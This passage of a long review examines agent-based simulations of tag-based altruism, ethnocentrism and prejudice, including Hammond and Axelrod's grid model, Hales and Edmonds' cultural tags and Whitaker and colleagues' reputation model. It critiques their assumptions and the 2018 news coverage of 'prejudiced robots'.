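Hammond and Axelrod described a tag as a "weak and possibly deceptive indicator of relatedness". It can deceive because color and strategy mutate independently, so an agent can share another's color and still defect. On this grid, though, color indicates relatedness fairly well. A neighbor of the same color descends from the same immigrant 89 percent of the time, and a neighbor descended from the same immigrant has the same color 95 percent of the time. By helping only its own color, an agent avoids helping most strangers and rarely refuses a relative.

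Axelrod, Hammond and Grafen (2004), in *Altruism via Kin-Selection Strategies That Rely on Arbitrary Tags*, explain this with Hamilton's rule, which says that selection favors helping when relatedness exceeds c/b. They measured relatedness as genetic similarity, meaning how much more likely a helper's neighbor is than the average agent to have the same helping trait. In their variant of the model, c/b was one third. After 2,000 periods, relatedness was 0.328 between neighbors with the same tag and −0.047 between neighbors with different tags. Favoritism evolves because helping insiders roughly breaks even, while helping outsiders is a loss.

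The value for insiders had been much higher, 0.626, after 25 periods. As clusters grow, offspring settle farther from their parents, and an agent's same-color neighbors become more distant relatives. Axelrod and colleagues argue that this keeps the population from cooperating completely within colors, because helping insiders becomes less worthwhile as clusters of helpers grow.

Agents that recognize kin directly do better than ethnocentric agents, as expected if color works only as a substitute for kinship. When some agents can tell whether a neighbor shares their ancestor, those that help only relatives make up about 76 percent of the population, and the ethnocentric share drops to 16 percent. Adding more colors narrows the gap because each family then tends to have a color to itself. With 36 colors, the two strategies are within ten percentage points of each other. When color is made less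 reliable, with a newborn's color mutating 30 percent of the time, unconditional cooperators overtake ethnocentric agents.

Meeting mostly agents of their own color also isn't enough to make ethnocentrism common. Suppose agents can meet anyone in the population but are ten times as likely to pick any given agent of their own color as one of another. With four colors, only about 11 percent become ethnocentric, fewer than when the preference is three to one. This preference does little to pair helpers with other helpers, because defectors of the same color benefit from it as much as helpers do. On the grid, helpers meet other helpers because they live among their own descendants.

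This weakens the comparison with Tajfel's schoolboys, who favored strangers because of a label that had nothing to do with family. In the simulation, the label is arbitrary only at the start. By the time favoritism dominates, a neighbor's color is good evidence of its ancestry and therefore its behavior. The simulation therefore doesn't explain why anyone would favor a stranger whose label still has no meaning.

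### How much depends on the map

Axelrod and Hammond showed that two features of the grid are essential, placing offspring near their parents and limiting interactions to neighbors. When they placed offspring in random cells, agents helped only 4.7 percent of the time and the ethnocentric share fell to 9 percent. When they kept offspring close but let agents choose partners from anywhere, agents helped 21.5 percent of the time. Neighborhoods also have to be small. The ethnocentric strategy does best with six neighbors and only ties with defection once each agent has sixteen. Rewiring a few connections to distant agents raises this limit slightly, to about twenty, but on a completely random network the ethnocentric strategy leads only with about four neighbors.

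Bausch (2015), in *The Geography of Ethnocentrism*, made such assumptions adjustable and found that small changes in where offspring settle greatly alter the odds of favoritism. Bausch concludes that the ethnocentric strategy emerges only when neighbors are very likely to be close relatives, so playing with neighbors is not enough by itself. This agrees with the evidence from ancestry and from random placement.

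Bausch also found that agents cooperate more when groups are dropped from the model, and took this as evidence against a link between ethnocentrism and cooperation. Hammond and Axelrod's figures only partly support this. At the normal cost of helping, agents without visible tags help as much as agents with them, and perhaps slightly more. When that cost is doubled, agents without visible tags help only a quarter as much as those with them. So the link does not hold in general, but tags can still sustain cooperation in harsher conditions.

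Even at the normal cost, the result changes when the grid is set up slightly differently. In the variant by Axelrod and colleagues, there are no immigrants and the grid always holds 2,000 agents, which leaves a fifth of the cells empty. In each period the program removes surplus agents at random and puts each surviving newborn in the free cell nearest its parent, which may be some distance away. Agents took 91 percent of their opportunities to help when tags were visible but only 15.6 percent when tags were hidden, although helping still cost only a third of the benefit. This is probably because newborns often land farther from their parents, so being neighbors is weaker evidence of kinship and a visible tag adds more information. When Axelrod and colleagues left only a tenth of the cells empty, which scattered families further, the rate of help with visible tags fell from 91 to 60 percent.

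The original work's main claim, that agents with no memory and no initial bias can come to favor their own color, therefore holds up. Later researchers who rebuilt the program got the same ranking of strategies. Discrimination can also support cooperation, but only for certain combinations of cost and geography. The claim that favoritism emerges under "minimal conditions" is true of the agents, which only need to tell one color from another, but not of their world, where families have to stay together in small neighborhoods.

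Axelrod and Hammond also claimed, more importantly for imitation, that offspring could acquire their traits through culture as well as genes. The program cannot show whether this is true, because newborns fill empty cells and inherit color and behavior together, whereas an imitator usually keeps its own color. A cultural version, such as the one in *Intragenerational Cultural Evolution and Ethnocentrism* (Hales and Edmonds, 2018), has to account for that difference.

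## What changes when strategies are imitated instead of inherited

Unlike a newborn on Hammond and Axelrod's grid, an agent that imitates during its lifetime can copy another agent's strategy, its tag, or both, and can choose whom to copy.

### Copying a strategy without its tag

Suppose three red agents are ethnocentric and three blue agents help nobody. Every agent meets every other agent once. An agent that helps loses 1 point, and the agent it helps gains 3. Each red agent exchanges help with the other two and earns 2 × (3 − 1) = 4 points, while the blue agents earn nothing. One blue agent then imitates a red one. The table shows the scores in the next round.

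| What the blue agent copies | What it becomes | Its score | Each original red agent | Each remaining blue agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag and strategy | Red, helps red | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Strategy only | Blue, helps blue | −2 | 4 | 3 |
| Tag only | Red, helps nobody | 9 | 3 | 0 |

If the blue agent copies both, favoritism spreads. The newcomer and the red agents all gain, and the remaining blue agents have even more reason to follow.

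A blue agent that copies only the strategy helps two other blue agents that give nothing back, so it ends up with the lowest score. A second imitator doesn't solve the problem. The two blue helpers would earn 1 point each, while the third blue agent, which still helps nobody, would earn 6. The red agents earn only 4, so even they would now tend to copy the third agent's refusal to help, and favoritism stops spreading. An agent that copies only the tag does best, because it receives help from the whole red group and gives none.

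The example assumes that the imitator learns "help my own tag" and not "help red". Jensen and Bornholdt (2017), in *Imitating the winner leads to discrimination*, simulated strategies that name a specific color. Their 10,000 agents sit on a grid and have permanent blue or green labels. Each agent's strategy is to help everyone, only blue agents, only green agents or nobody. Agents copy their neighbors' strategies, and the chance of choosing a particular neighbor is proportional to exp(w × that neighbor's payoff). A higher w makes agents more likely to copy their most successful neighbors.

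All agents began by helping nobody. When w was low and the benefit of helping was more than four times the cost, nearly everyone came to help everyone. When w was above about 0.03, discrimination prevailed at most levels of benefit, and all the agents in a region helped the same color, regardless of their own. They helped the local majority's color if the benefit was more than about four times the cost, and the minority's color if the benefit was slightly less than that.

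Payoff-biased imitation clearly caused this discrimination, since it appeared only when payoffs strongly influenced copying. Making help more valuable does not necessarily prevent it. Jensen and Bornholdt calculated that in a line of blue agents with a single green one, refusing to help the green agent wins once w exceeds ln 2 / 2, or about 0.35, however large the benefit of help. At that value, one extra point makes a neighbor about 1.4 times as likely to be copied.

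The result is a hierarchy, however, not in-group favoritism. In a region where every agent follows the rule "help blue", blue agents favor their own group and green agents favor the other group. If three quarters of the agents there are blue, the average agent appears to favor its own group. An experimenter who reports only the average could mistake the hierarchy for in-group favoritism.

### A fixed marker and a tag that can spread

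Hales and Edmonds gave each agent a cultural tag that it can change, such as a style of dress, and a fixed trait that they call an ethnic marker. The ethnic marker could stand for anything that others can see but can't easily imitate. Each agent also has its own definition of its in-group, which may include everyone, agents with the same cultural tag, agents with the same ethnic marker, or only agents that match on both. Two further traits determine whether it helps insiders and whether it helps outsiders. Everything except the ethnic marker starts at random.

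The 1,000 agents have no fixed neighbors. In each cycle, every agent picks a random partner from its in-group, or from the whole population if its in-group is empty, and decides whether to give up 0.1 points so that the partner gains 0.2. It then compares its score with that of a random agent from the whole population. If that agent scored higher, the first agent copies all of its traits except the ethnic marker. Finally, each trait the agent can change has a 0.1 percent chance of changing at random, except the cultural tag, which has a 1 percent chance.

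Without copying, these random changes would leave about a quarter of the population with each of the four helping strategies, and about a quarter with each of the four definitions of the in-group. With copying and two ethnic groups of equal size, 87 percent of agents helped insiders and refused outsiders. About 80 percent defined insiders by the cultural tag alone, 20 percent used the tag and the ethnic marker together, and almost none used the ethnic marker alone. The results were much the same when Hales and Edmonds started every agent as purely ethnocentric.

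Imitation therefore produced strong favoritism based on a tag agents could copy, but only weak favoritism based on the fixed marker. Donations between the two ethnic groups made up 40 percent of the total, compared with the 50 percent expected if agents had ignored ethnicity.

As in the earlier tag simulations, free riders eventually ruin each cultural group, and agents with unused tags start new ones. No group lasted more than 500 cycles. Cooperation continues because random changes create new tags ten times as often as they alter any one helping rule.

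Agents that require a match on both markers before helping are at a disadvantage when groups are small. If a group has only two members, neither helps the other when they differ in ethnicity, but the extra requirement makes no difference when they match, and the group can grow. Among groups of this kind that reached ten members, almost 70 percent had matching ethnic markers when they had only two members, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

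Agents of the other ethnicity then join by copying the successful members, including the requirement. The group becomes ethnically mixed, but its members help only those of their own ethnicity. A large group also produces many new groups with the same rules, because its members' tags occasionally change. In some runs ethnic discrimination spread to most of the population this way, while in others it faded or came and went.

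The numbers of agents and ethnic groups affect how often this happens. In populations of fewer than 500, about 40 percent of agents on average required both markers to match, and in some runs more than 90 percent did, because one large group could displace the rest. In much larger populations, the share settled at about 10 percent. It fell to 4 percent with four ethnic groups and 2 percent with eight, since small groups were less likely to be uniform by chance.

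Two assumptions matter more for what the model can show about imitation: agents look for partners inside their in-group, but they look for successful agents to copy in the whole population. When Hales and Edmonds relaxed these assumptions, they got similar results only as long as agents were considerably more likely to stay within their group when interacting than when imitating. The model therefore assumes that agents prefer to interact with insiders, and explains how they come to define who is an insider and to help insiders.

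The other assumption is that agents copy everything they can. Hales and Edmonds call this critical because they think cooperation would be unlikely if agents could copy only the traits that benefit them. The last row of the table above shows why, since a single imitator does best by copying the tag but not the helping. The result is therefore least reliable for agents that can work out which of another agent's habits earned its score.

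### When agents also copy group membership

In Traulsen and Nowak's model, agents could help only others with the same tag, so favoritism never had to compete with helping everyone. *Evolution of in-group favoritism* (Fu, Tarnita and colleagues, 2012) removed this restriction. Each agent belongs to one of M groups, and all agents interact with one another. A strategy consists of the probability p of helping an insider and the probability q of helping an outsider. Imitators copy a successful agent's strategy and group membership, with occasional random errors in both.

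When payoffs have only a weak influence on copying, imitation favors the strategies that lie below the line

q = K(p − 1/2) + 1/2

where K depends on the benefit and cost of helping, the number of groups and the two error rates. If K is positive, the most favored strategy is to help all insiders and no outsiders. If K lies between −1 and 0, the most favored strategy is to help nobody, but agents still help insiders somewhat more often on average. Below −1, they help outsiders more often. This happens when helping doesn't pay and most meetings are between insiders, so that agents save more by refusing insiders than by refusing outsiders.

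For a large population with rare errors in copying strategies, K is positive when

b/c > [ν(ν + 2)² + M(ν² + 3ν + 3)] / [(M − 1)ν(ν + 2)]

where ν is the population size times the probability that an agent moves to a random group. With ten groups, the benefit must be about 17.7 times the cost when ν = 0.1, but only 2.9 times when ν = 1 and 2.1 times when ν = 3. At ν = 20 the requirement rises again, to 3.6. If agents rarely switch at random, they all end up in one group, where free riders can exploit everybody. If they switch too often, group membership no longer indicates who will help. Fu and colleagues consider this link between group and strategy essential for favoritism.

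Having more groups makes favoritism easier to sustain. According to the formula, at the best switching rate, the benefit of helping must be about 7.2 times the cost with two groups, 2.1 times with ten and 1.2 times with a hundred. Hales and Edmonds found the opposite for ethnic groups, but their agents couldn't change ethnicity. Extra groups that agents can join give helpers more places to start again after free riders take over, whereas extra fixed markers only divide the potential partners more finely.

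A weaker bias, in which agents help insiders more than outsiders on average but may help both less than half the time, arises much more easily. With at least three groups and enough random switching, it appears at any ratio of benefit to cost. In some simulations by Fu and colleagues, a stronger tendency to imitate successful agents increased favoritism up to a point, then moved the population toward helping nobody.

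### How a symbol comes to predict behavior

Free riders can make a tag unreliable in the donation game because they gain by looking like helpers. This problem disappears in a coordination game, where two agents do well only if they make compatible choices, like drivers keeping to the same side of the road. An agent with a misleading tag attracts partners who expect it to choose differently, so both the agent and its partners lose.

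A symbol can start to predict behavior when two communities with different customs mix. Suppose that in one town 80 percent of people choose A and 80 percent wear triangles, while in a second town of equal size 80 percent choose B and 80 percent wear circles. Within each town, the shape a person wears is unrelated to what they choose. If the towns mix completely, 34 percent of the combined population wear triangles and choose A, 34 percent wear circles and choose B, and each of the other two combinations accounts for 16 percent. Now 68 percent of triangle wearers choose A, and 68 percent of circle wearers choose B.

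Two people with the same shape then make the same choice about 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for two people picked at random. So people with a common combination of shape and choice do slightly better if they prefer partners with their own shape. When others copy both traits from the same successful person, the link between shape and choice grows stronger, and so does the reason to prefer one's own shape. The link weakens if people copy a shape from one person and a choice from another. Too much migration also keeps it from lasting, because the towns' customs become the same and shape no longer helps predict a person's choice.

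Efferson, Lalive and Fehr (2008), in *The Coevolution of Cultural Groups and Ingroup Favoritism*, tested this process with people. They divided populations of ten players into two subpopulations of five. In each of 80 periods, players chose a letter, A or B, and a shape, triangle or circle. Two players who both chose A earned 41 points each in the first subpopulation and 21 in the second, and the reverse was true for B. Players whose letters differed earned 1 point each. In every period, one random player from each subpopulation secretly switched places, so nobody could be sure which custom applied. Players could request a partner with their own shape or accept anyone from their current subpopulation.

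In the control condition, a computer randomly reassigned the shapes after players had chosen them, so a player's shape could never predict their behavior. Players in this condition requested a partner with their own shape about half the time throughout. When players kept the shapes they had chosen, shape and behavior became increasingly linked, and 87 percent of players requested a partner with their own shape in the last five periods. Players who kept their shapes earned an average of 27.5 points per period, compared with 20.8 in the control condition.

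Requests were free in this experiment, so players in the control condition could have been indifferent or mildly preferred their own shape. In a second experiment, players paid 1 point whenever they requested and got a partner with the same shape. In later periods, 55 to 60 percent still requested a partner with the same shape when shapes could become informative. Only 15 to 25 percent did so when A and B paid equally well in both subpopulations, or when players had to keep their first shape throughout. A few players may have liked their own shape for its own sake, but most wanted partners with the same shape only when it helped them coordinate.

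The experiment measured which partners people preferred, not how they treated them, and the preference had a practical reason, so it doesn't meet the strict definition of in-group favoritism. The link between shape and behavior grew mostly because players who had just earned the best payoff kept both their shape and their choice, so imitating others was not the main cause. The experiment does support the importance of changing or keeping shape and choice together, and of having a tag that can change. The importance of a changeable tag fits the finding by Hales and Edmonds that agents rarely relied on a fixed marker alone.

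### Copying the successful, the majority or one's own group

If agents compare themselves with the whole population, imitating successful individuals tends to make groups more alike, because the strategy that earns the most spreads everywhere. Differences between groups can survive if a strategy's payoff depends on local custom, as in the coordination game. In the donation game, imitating successful individuals also favors free riders.

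Agents can avoid this by copying successful groups instead. In the table of six agents, the red group with a free rider has scores of 3, 3, 3 and 9, an average of 4.5. The red group in which everyone helps averages 6. An agent that copies the highest-scoring individual copies the free rider, while one that copies a member of the highest-scoring group copies a helper. *When groups attract* (2026) reports simulations in which these two ways of copying compete. Copying successful groups promoted cooperation, cooperation in turn favored copying successful groups, and groups of intermediate size gave cooperators the largest advantage. These results concern cooperation rather than the treatment of outsiders, but they suggest how generosity within a group could survive imitation.

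Conformity has a different effect, which depends on whom agents observe. Suppose 60 percent of red agents and 40 percent of blue agents refuse to help outsiders, and every agent adopts the most common behavior among three others it observes. If agents observe only their own group, the shares become about 65 and 35 percent after one round and 72 and 28 percent after two, so the difference grows from 20 points to more than 40. If they observe equal numbers from both groups on average, half of the agents they observe refuse on average, and the difference between the groups vanishes in one round.

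Conformity amplifies whatever behavior is already common, so it can lock in favoritism, but it can just as easily lock in equal treatment or a preference for outsiders. Conformity alone therefore can't explain favoritism among language-model agents. An explanation also has to identify what made favoritism more common than the alternatives in the first place.

The third habit is to copy agents that are similar to oneself, which includes in-group learning. In *Copy the In-group*, Montrey and Shultz tested whether people do this when the groups are meaningless. They randomly assigned American adults to two color-coded groups and had them guess which of two nests a simulated rabbit was in, over 20 rounds. In each round, participants chose three earlier players from either group and saw their guesses. They could also pay for a hint that was right two thirds of the time. Participants earned money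 for their own correct guesses. The people they copied had already finished playing, so copying them couldn't earn a favor in return.

Among the 324 participants in the first experiment who had someone to observe, 62 percent of agreements were with insiders. Much of this came from whom they chose to watch, since 61 percent of the players they observed were insiders. But the bias remained after Montrey and Shultz accounted for this, and it appeared even among participants who said their own group was no more reliable than the other. In the second experiment, the bias was strongest when people had little information. Sanchez (2022), in *Even completely arbitrary group membership has a surprisingly strong influence*, reports that 71 percent of agreements were with insiders when participants observed one person per round, 65 with two, 60 with three and 56 with four.

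In-group copying may be a reasonable shortcut. *A Rational Framework for Group-Based Selective Social Learning* suggests that it often leads people to copy the same individuals they would choose by carefully judging whose preferences match their own, with much less effort. In the rabbit game, neither group had better information, so participants lost little by favoring their own. Montrey told Sanchez that a key open question is whether people would still do so when it was riskier or they stood to lose more.

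This preference for copying insiders made the groups' behavior diverge, even though everyone could observe both groups. On average, a participant's guesses differed from those of insiders in the previous generation in 24.0 places, and from those of outsiders in 25.8. The gap was small, but it grew from one generation to the next. Montrey and Shultz (2022) found a similar effect in *Ingroup-Biased Copying Promotes Cultural Diversity and Complexity*, which simulated 400 agents in 20 groups. Agents could learn skills from anyone, but when they sought out their own group 80 or 90 percent of the time, skills spread more slowly between groups, and each group had time to develop its own.

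Neither study measured helping, and an agent that copies insiders may still treat everyone equally. In-group copying contributes to favoritism indirectly, by preserving differences between groups that make a label useful for predicting behavior. If red agents follow one convention and blue agents another, each has a practical reason to prefer its own color, as the players with triangles and circles did. But if both groups learn to help everyone, in-group copying gives neither group a reason to stop helping outsiders.

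## Prejudice copied within groups that track reputation

The simulation in *Indirect Reciprocity and the Evolution of Prejudicial Groups* (Whitaker, Colombo and Rand, 2018) combines in-group copying with help that leaves the helper worse off. Its agents also have reputations, which give them some protection from the free riders that ruined groups in the tag simulations. Agents that help others earn a good reputation, and strangers who see it become more willing to help them. Researchers call this indirect reciprocity because third parties return the help. News reports in 2018 presented the results as evidence that robots could become prejudiced by copying one another.

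### The agents and their groups

Each of the 100 agents has a fixed trait. Most runs have five traits, each shared by 20 agents. Every agent also has a prejudice level of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, which determines how much it discounts the reputation of outsiders. It applies the same discount to all outsiders and gives insiders no bonus.

An agent's group consists of the agents that share both its trait and its prejudice level. Two red agents with levels of 0 and 0.5 are therefore outsiders to each other.

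In each generation the agents play 5,000 donation games, so each agent is the potential donor about 50 times. The donor's partner is an insider with probability S and an outsider otherwise. The donor compares its partner's reputation with its own, then follows one of three yes-or-no rules on whether to help, depending on whether the partner's reputation is lower, equal or higher.

At the end of the generation, each agent has a 10 percent chance of copying another. With probability P it picks from its own group (in-group learning), and otherwise it picks from the whole population (global learning). In both cases, an agent's chance of being picked is proportional to its payoff, after a small adjustment that keeps every value above zero. The imitator copies the other agent's helping rules and prejudice level but keeps its own trait, and each copied item has a 1 percent chance of changing at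 random. Payoffs and reputations then return to zero. Most runs last 50,000 generations, and the results are averages of ten runs.

In the paper, a high P means that agents mostly copy members of their own group. One sentence reverses this definition and equates a high P with out-group learning.

Insiders have the same prejudice level by definition, so copying one can't change an agent's level, except through a random error. About ten agents copy someone in each generation. When P is 0.9, on average only one of them chooses from the whole population and so could adopt a different level. Across the population, a random error affects an agent's prejudice level about once every ten generations. Prejudice therefore spreads through global learning, while in-group learning spreads helping rules within a group.

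### How a discount becomes a refusal

Every agent has two reputations, each between −5 and +5. Its universal reputation ignores prejudice, while its in-group reputation reflects how its own group judges it. Both rise by one point when the agent helps someone. Both fall by one point when it refuses, unless the refusal is justified because the partner's reputation was below the agent's own. When the partner is an outsider, the agent's group applies the agent's prejudice before comparing the two reputations.

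Suppose a donor has a score of 3 on both reputations and follows the rule that became most common: help partners whose reputation is at least equal to its own. It meets an outsider with a universal reputation of 4. Without prejudice, the donor would help. At a prejudice level of 0.5, the outsider counts as 4 × (1 − 0.5) = 2, so the donor refuses. The donor's group also counts the outsider as a 2 and excuses the refusal, so the donor's in-group reputation stays at 3. Its universal reputation, which is judged without the discount, falls to 2 because the outsider's 4 is higher than the donor's 3.

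The same formula has the opposite effect when reputations are negative. The table compares the donor above with one that has an in-group reputation of −3 and meets an outsider with a reputation of −4.

| Prejudice level | Outsider at 4 counts as | Donor at 3 | Outsider at −4 counts as | Donor at −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | helps | −4 | refuses |
| 0.25 | 3 | helps | −3 | helps |
| 0.5 | 2 | refuses | −2 | helps |
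| 0.75 | 1 | refuses | −1 | helps |
| 1 | 0 | refuses | 0 | helps |

Prejudice moves a bad reputation up toward zero, so it can make a donor more generous to outsiders with poor records. The methods section has no exception that prevents this, but the flaw probably has little effect on the main results. An agent that follows the common rule starts each generation with an in-group reputation of zero, which never falls because the agent refuses to donate only when its group will excuse the refusal. Such an agent is too generous to a disreputable outsider only if it is fully prejudiced and its own reputation is still zero.

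The five levels of prejudice also differ less in practice than their names suggest. At the mildest level, a donor treats an outsider with the top reputation of 5 as if it had 3.75. That donor therefore refuses every outsider once its own in-group reputation reaches 4, while a fully prejudiced donor does so once its own reaches 1. Agents have about 50 turns to earn a few points, so many can reach 4 early in a generation. The average prejudice level is therefore only a rough guide to how often outsiders get help.

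### Prejudice, contact and learning

In the first experiment, every agent started with zero prejudice and with random helping rules and random values of S and P. Within 10,000 generations, prejudice had reached high levels, and agents mostly met and copied insiders. Cooperation also became common, although agents missed out on help between groups.

According to Whitaker and colleagues, prejudiced agents gain because they avoid helping outsiders that may never help in return. Unprejudiced agents keep giving to prejudiced outsiders and get little back. Over time, unprejudiced groups tended to adopt the rule of helping nobody, so agents with a prejudice level of zero weren't always generous.

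In later experiments, Whitaker and colleagues fixed S and P for all agents. Frequent contact with outsiders kept prejudice low, and the rules for reputation may explain this. If S is 0.8, an agent that helps every insider and refuses every outsider has about 40 turns with insiders and 10 with outsiders, so its universal reputation rises far more often than it falls. If S is 0.1, the same agent has about 5 turns with insiders and 45 with outsiders. Its universal reputation collapses, and unprejudiced outsiders, who are most of the agents it meets, refuse to help it.

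Global learning also lowered average prejudice at every level of contact, and it increased cooperation. Meeting more insiders generally increased both cooperation and prejudice. Populations can therefore cooperate equally often with very different amounts of prejudice. In each of the combinations below, agents helped in about 70 percent of games.

| Chance of meeting an insider (S) | Chance of copying an insider (P) | Average prejudice |
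|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 to 0.1 |
| 0.2 to 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 to 0.4 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 to 0.7 |

Prejudice was lower on average under global learning, but it varied more. With P at 0.3 or 0.5, and at least a fifth of meetings between insiders, the standard deviation of prejudice was between 0.3 and 0.4. With P at 0.9 it was between 0.07 and 0.18. Global learning lets an agent adopt any prejudice level in the population, so highly prejudiced agents occasionally appeared alongside groups with little prejudice. An engineer who made agents learn globally might get less prejudice on average but a less predictable result.

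### Minorities and the number of groups

Whitaker and colleagues also compared two populations of 100 agents with only two traits, one split 50/50 and the other 90/10. All agents started without prejudice, and both S and P were 0.5. Prejudice became much more common in the unequal population, where it began in the minority and then spread to the majority. *Spreading of intolerance under economic stress* (Martinez-Vaquero and Cuesta, 2014) had reported a similar result. Its agents each had one of two visible labels, and intolerance could emerge in minorities when economic stress was high enough.

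Whitaker and colleagues explain that insiders are more likely to copy a successful prejudiced agent when the group is small. This doesn't fit their rules, since insiders already share the same prejudice level. The way agents find partners may be a better explanation. At the start, the only outsiders a majority agent can meet are the ten minority agents. The 90 majority agents have about 25 turns each with outsiders, so they direct about 2,250 offers of help at the minority. If everyone helped, each minority agent would receive about 250 donations in a generation and each majority agent only about 28. Majority agents would then gain a lot by refusing outsiders, and global learners would mostly copy the minority, whatever its prejudice level. The experiment therefore can't show that being a minority makes agents prejudiced, because it changes more than group size.

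Prejudice was hard to reverse once everyone had it. When all agents started at level 1, average prejudice fell as the number of traits increased, but only if nine meetings in ten were with outsiders. If random errors make ten agents unprejudiced and all agents have the same trait, these ten belong to one group, and every outsider they meet is prejudiced. If the ten are split evenly between two traits, each has five unprejudiced outsiders to exchange help with, and if they are split evenly among five traits, each has eight. More traits therefore allow unprejudiced agents to benefit from contact with outsiders, but not if such contact is rare.

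### How much of the prejudice comes from copying

Random errors introduce prejudice into the population, and payoff-biased copying then makes it more or less common. To measure the effect of this copying, we would need to know how much prejudice the errors produce on their own. Whitaker and colleagues report no runs in which agents copied others regardless of payoff, but we can estimate the result of such runs from the model's rules.

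Prejudice can't fall below zero, and no setting makes an agent prefer outsiders. If an error is equally likely to produce any of the five levels, errors alone would eventually bring average prejudice to 0.5. In each generation, an agent has a 10 percent chance of copying and, if it copies, a 1 percent chance of an error in its prejudice level, so it averages one error per thousand generations. After 10,000 generations, a typical chain of copies would have passed through about ten such errors, enough to bring the average close to 0.5. A rise in prejudice from zero is therefore weak evidence that success made it spread.

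Errors alone would produce an average prejudice of 0.5. The average of 0.6 to 0.7 in populations that mostly meet and copy insiders therefore suggests that copying successful agents raised prejudice somewhat. An average of 0.3 to 0.4 is below that baseline, and the standard deviation in those runs is close to the 0.35 expected from levels chosen at random. In these simulations, payoff-biased copying had its clearest effect when contact with outsiders was frequent, reducing prejudice to between 0 and 0.1.

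The evidence that copying made agents seek out insiders is stronger. S and P started at random values and could have moved in either direction, but both rose. However, preferring to interact with insiders is different from treating outsiders worse.

The high cost of helping also favors prejudice. In all the runs, helping costs the helper 0.7 times the recipient's benefit. If the benefit is 1 point, everyone helps, and S is 0.8, an agent gives and receives about 50 donations and ends with 50 × (1 − 0.7) = 15 points. If it could refuse its ten outsiders without losing any help itself, it would save 7 points and end with 22, and other agents would be about 1.4 times as likely to copy it. With a cost of 0.1, the same refusals would raise its payoff only from 45 to 46, and others would be barely more likely to copy it.

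Whitaker and colleagues call their ratio conservative because donors give up a relatively large amount. That makes it a conservative test of cooperation, but it favors prejudice, and they acknowledge that a lower ratio would produce less prejudice overall. They also didn't need a high ratio to get interesting behavior. *A Dominant Social Comparison Heuristic Unites Alternative Mechanisms* (Whitaker, Colombo and colleagues, 2016) tested the model they built on, without any prejudice, and found that the same kind of reputation rule kept cooperation above 90 percent at a ratio of 0.1 and close to 90 percent at 0.85.

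### What the groups are allowed to excuse

The model also assumes that groups tolerate their members' prejudice. If the donor's group had judged its refusal by the outsider's real reputation of 4, the donor's in-group reputation would have fallen from 3 to 2. Insiders with a reputation of 3 would then have stopped helping it, so prejudice would have lost it help inside the group as well as outside. Whitaker and colleagues didn't test this version, though they note that other rules for judging refusals are possible.

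In earlier models, favoritism also depended on what groups approve of. *Groupwise information sharing promotes ingroup favoritism in indirect reciprocity* (Nakamura and Masuda, 2012) describes favoritism as a known consequence of double standards, such as judging help to an insider as good but help to an outsider as bad. The paper's own model suggests that favoritism can also arise because members share information about reputations within their group.

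Defining groups by shared prejudice is less common. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Stereotyping by strategy standing diversifies cooperation patterns in indirect reciprocity*, observe that models of stereotyping typically assign groups in advance. In Whitaker and colleagues' model, the traits are assigned but the prejudice levels can change, so new groups can form during a run. The drawback is that an agent's group is no longer an arbitrary label. It identifies agents with the same attitude to outsiders, and the model assumes everyone can see this attitude. An agent whose prejudice level changes also immediately becomes an outsider to its former group, even if its behavior has not changed.

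Judging others by group doesn't have to reduce cooperation. In Wei and colleagues' model, rare newcomers sometimes ignore a partner's personal reputation and rely on the average reputation of the established population. The number of stable combinations of a moral rule and a cooperative strategy rose from 25 when newcomers never did this to 60 when they always did. This shortcut can lead a newcomer to help somebody with a bad personal record because the population as a whole has a good one. Whitaker and colleagues' discount can't produce such help because it lowers every good reputation outside the group.

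In *Modelling prejudice and its effect on societal prosperity* (2022), Mohan, Verma and Rao criticize the assumptions that an agent is equally prejudiced against all outside groups and that it acts on reputations shared by the whole population. In their model, 1,000 agents remember past meetings, listen to a small circle within their group and can have a different level of prejudice against each outside group. An agent's prejudice rises after a meeting with an outsider that brings it a high payoff and falls after one that brings a low payoff. Although prejudice directly affected only meetings between groups, it left insiders relatively better off, and groups with more prejudiced members prospered more. However, prejudiced agents started with an average prejudice of 0.5, so the model shows how existing prejudice can be beneficial but doesn't explain how it begins.

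Copying successful agents also doesn't strengthen every kind of group loyalty. *The evolution of strongly-held group identities through agent-based cooperation* (Whitaker, Colombo and Dunham, 2021) used the same population size, number of games and cost ratio to study agents that could replace part of their personal reputation with one shared by a group. Free riders took advantage of the shared reputation, and attachment to the group stayed negligible. Attachment averaged more than 85 percent of the maximum when attached agents refused to help or copy members that claimed at least as much loyalty but contributed less.

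### From simulated agents to prejudiced robots

In *Could AI robots develop prejudice on their own?* (2018), Cardiff University announced that groups of autonomous machines could show prejudice "by simply identifying, copying and learning this behaviour from one another". It also said that the findings came from computer simulations, and quoted Whitaker as saying that such machines "could in future be susceptible" to prejudice. According to the research-assessment entry for *Indirect reciprocity and the evolution of prejudicial groups*, 25 international news outlets covered the work.

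Fox News' *Study: How robots can become 'racist and sexist'* described thousands of simulations on "robot brains". Each agent was actually a short list of numbers and yes-or-no rules, with no race, sex or information about people. World Economic Forum's *How AI can develop its own biases* (2018) was more careful, explaining that the prejudice was against anyone different and was limited to the simulation. But it also suggested that the agents had learned that insiders would return their generosity. The agents only copied the rules of agents with high payoffs, without predicting how insiders would behave or having any information about why those rules had worked.

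Supercomputing Wales' *Measuring prejudice in autonomous agents* quotes Whitaker calling the project "quite abstract, and fundamental" and says the researchers assumed that agents with similar prejudices would tend to group together. The paper suggests a narrower application than the headlines did, to devices that depend on one another's resources but may never meet again, such as phones that relay each other's messages. For the simulated process to occur there, a phone would need access to other phones' reputations, prejudice levels and gains, and be able to copy their complete rules. Its designers would also have to include a setting that discounts outsiders.

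## Group bias in agents that learn from reward alone

In nearly all the simulations so far, agents copied or inherited their strategies from others. *Emergence of cooperation under punishment* (2024) contrasts copying with reinforcement learning, in which a player learns only from the results of its own actions. If agents that learn this way also come to prefer their own group, group bias doesn't require imitation.

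### From pixels to actions

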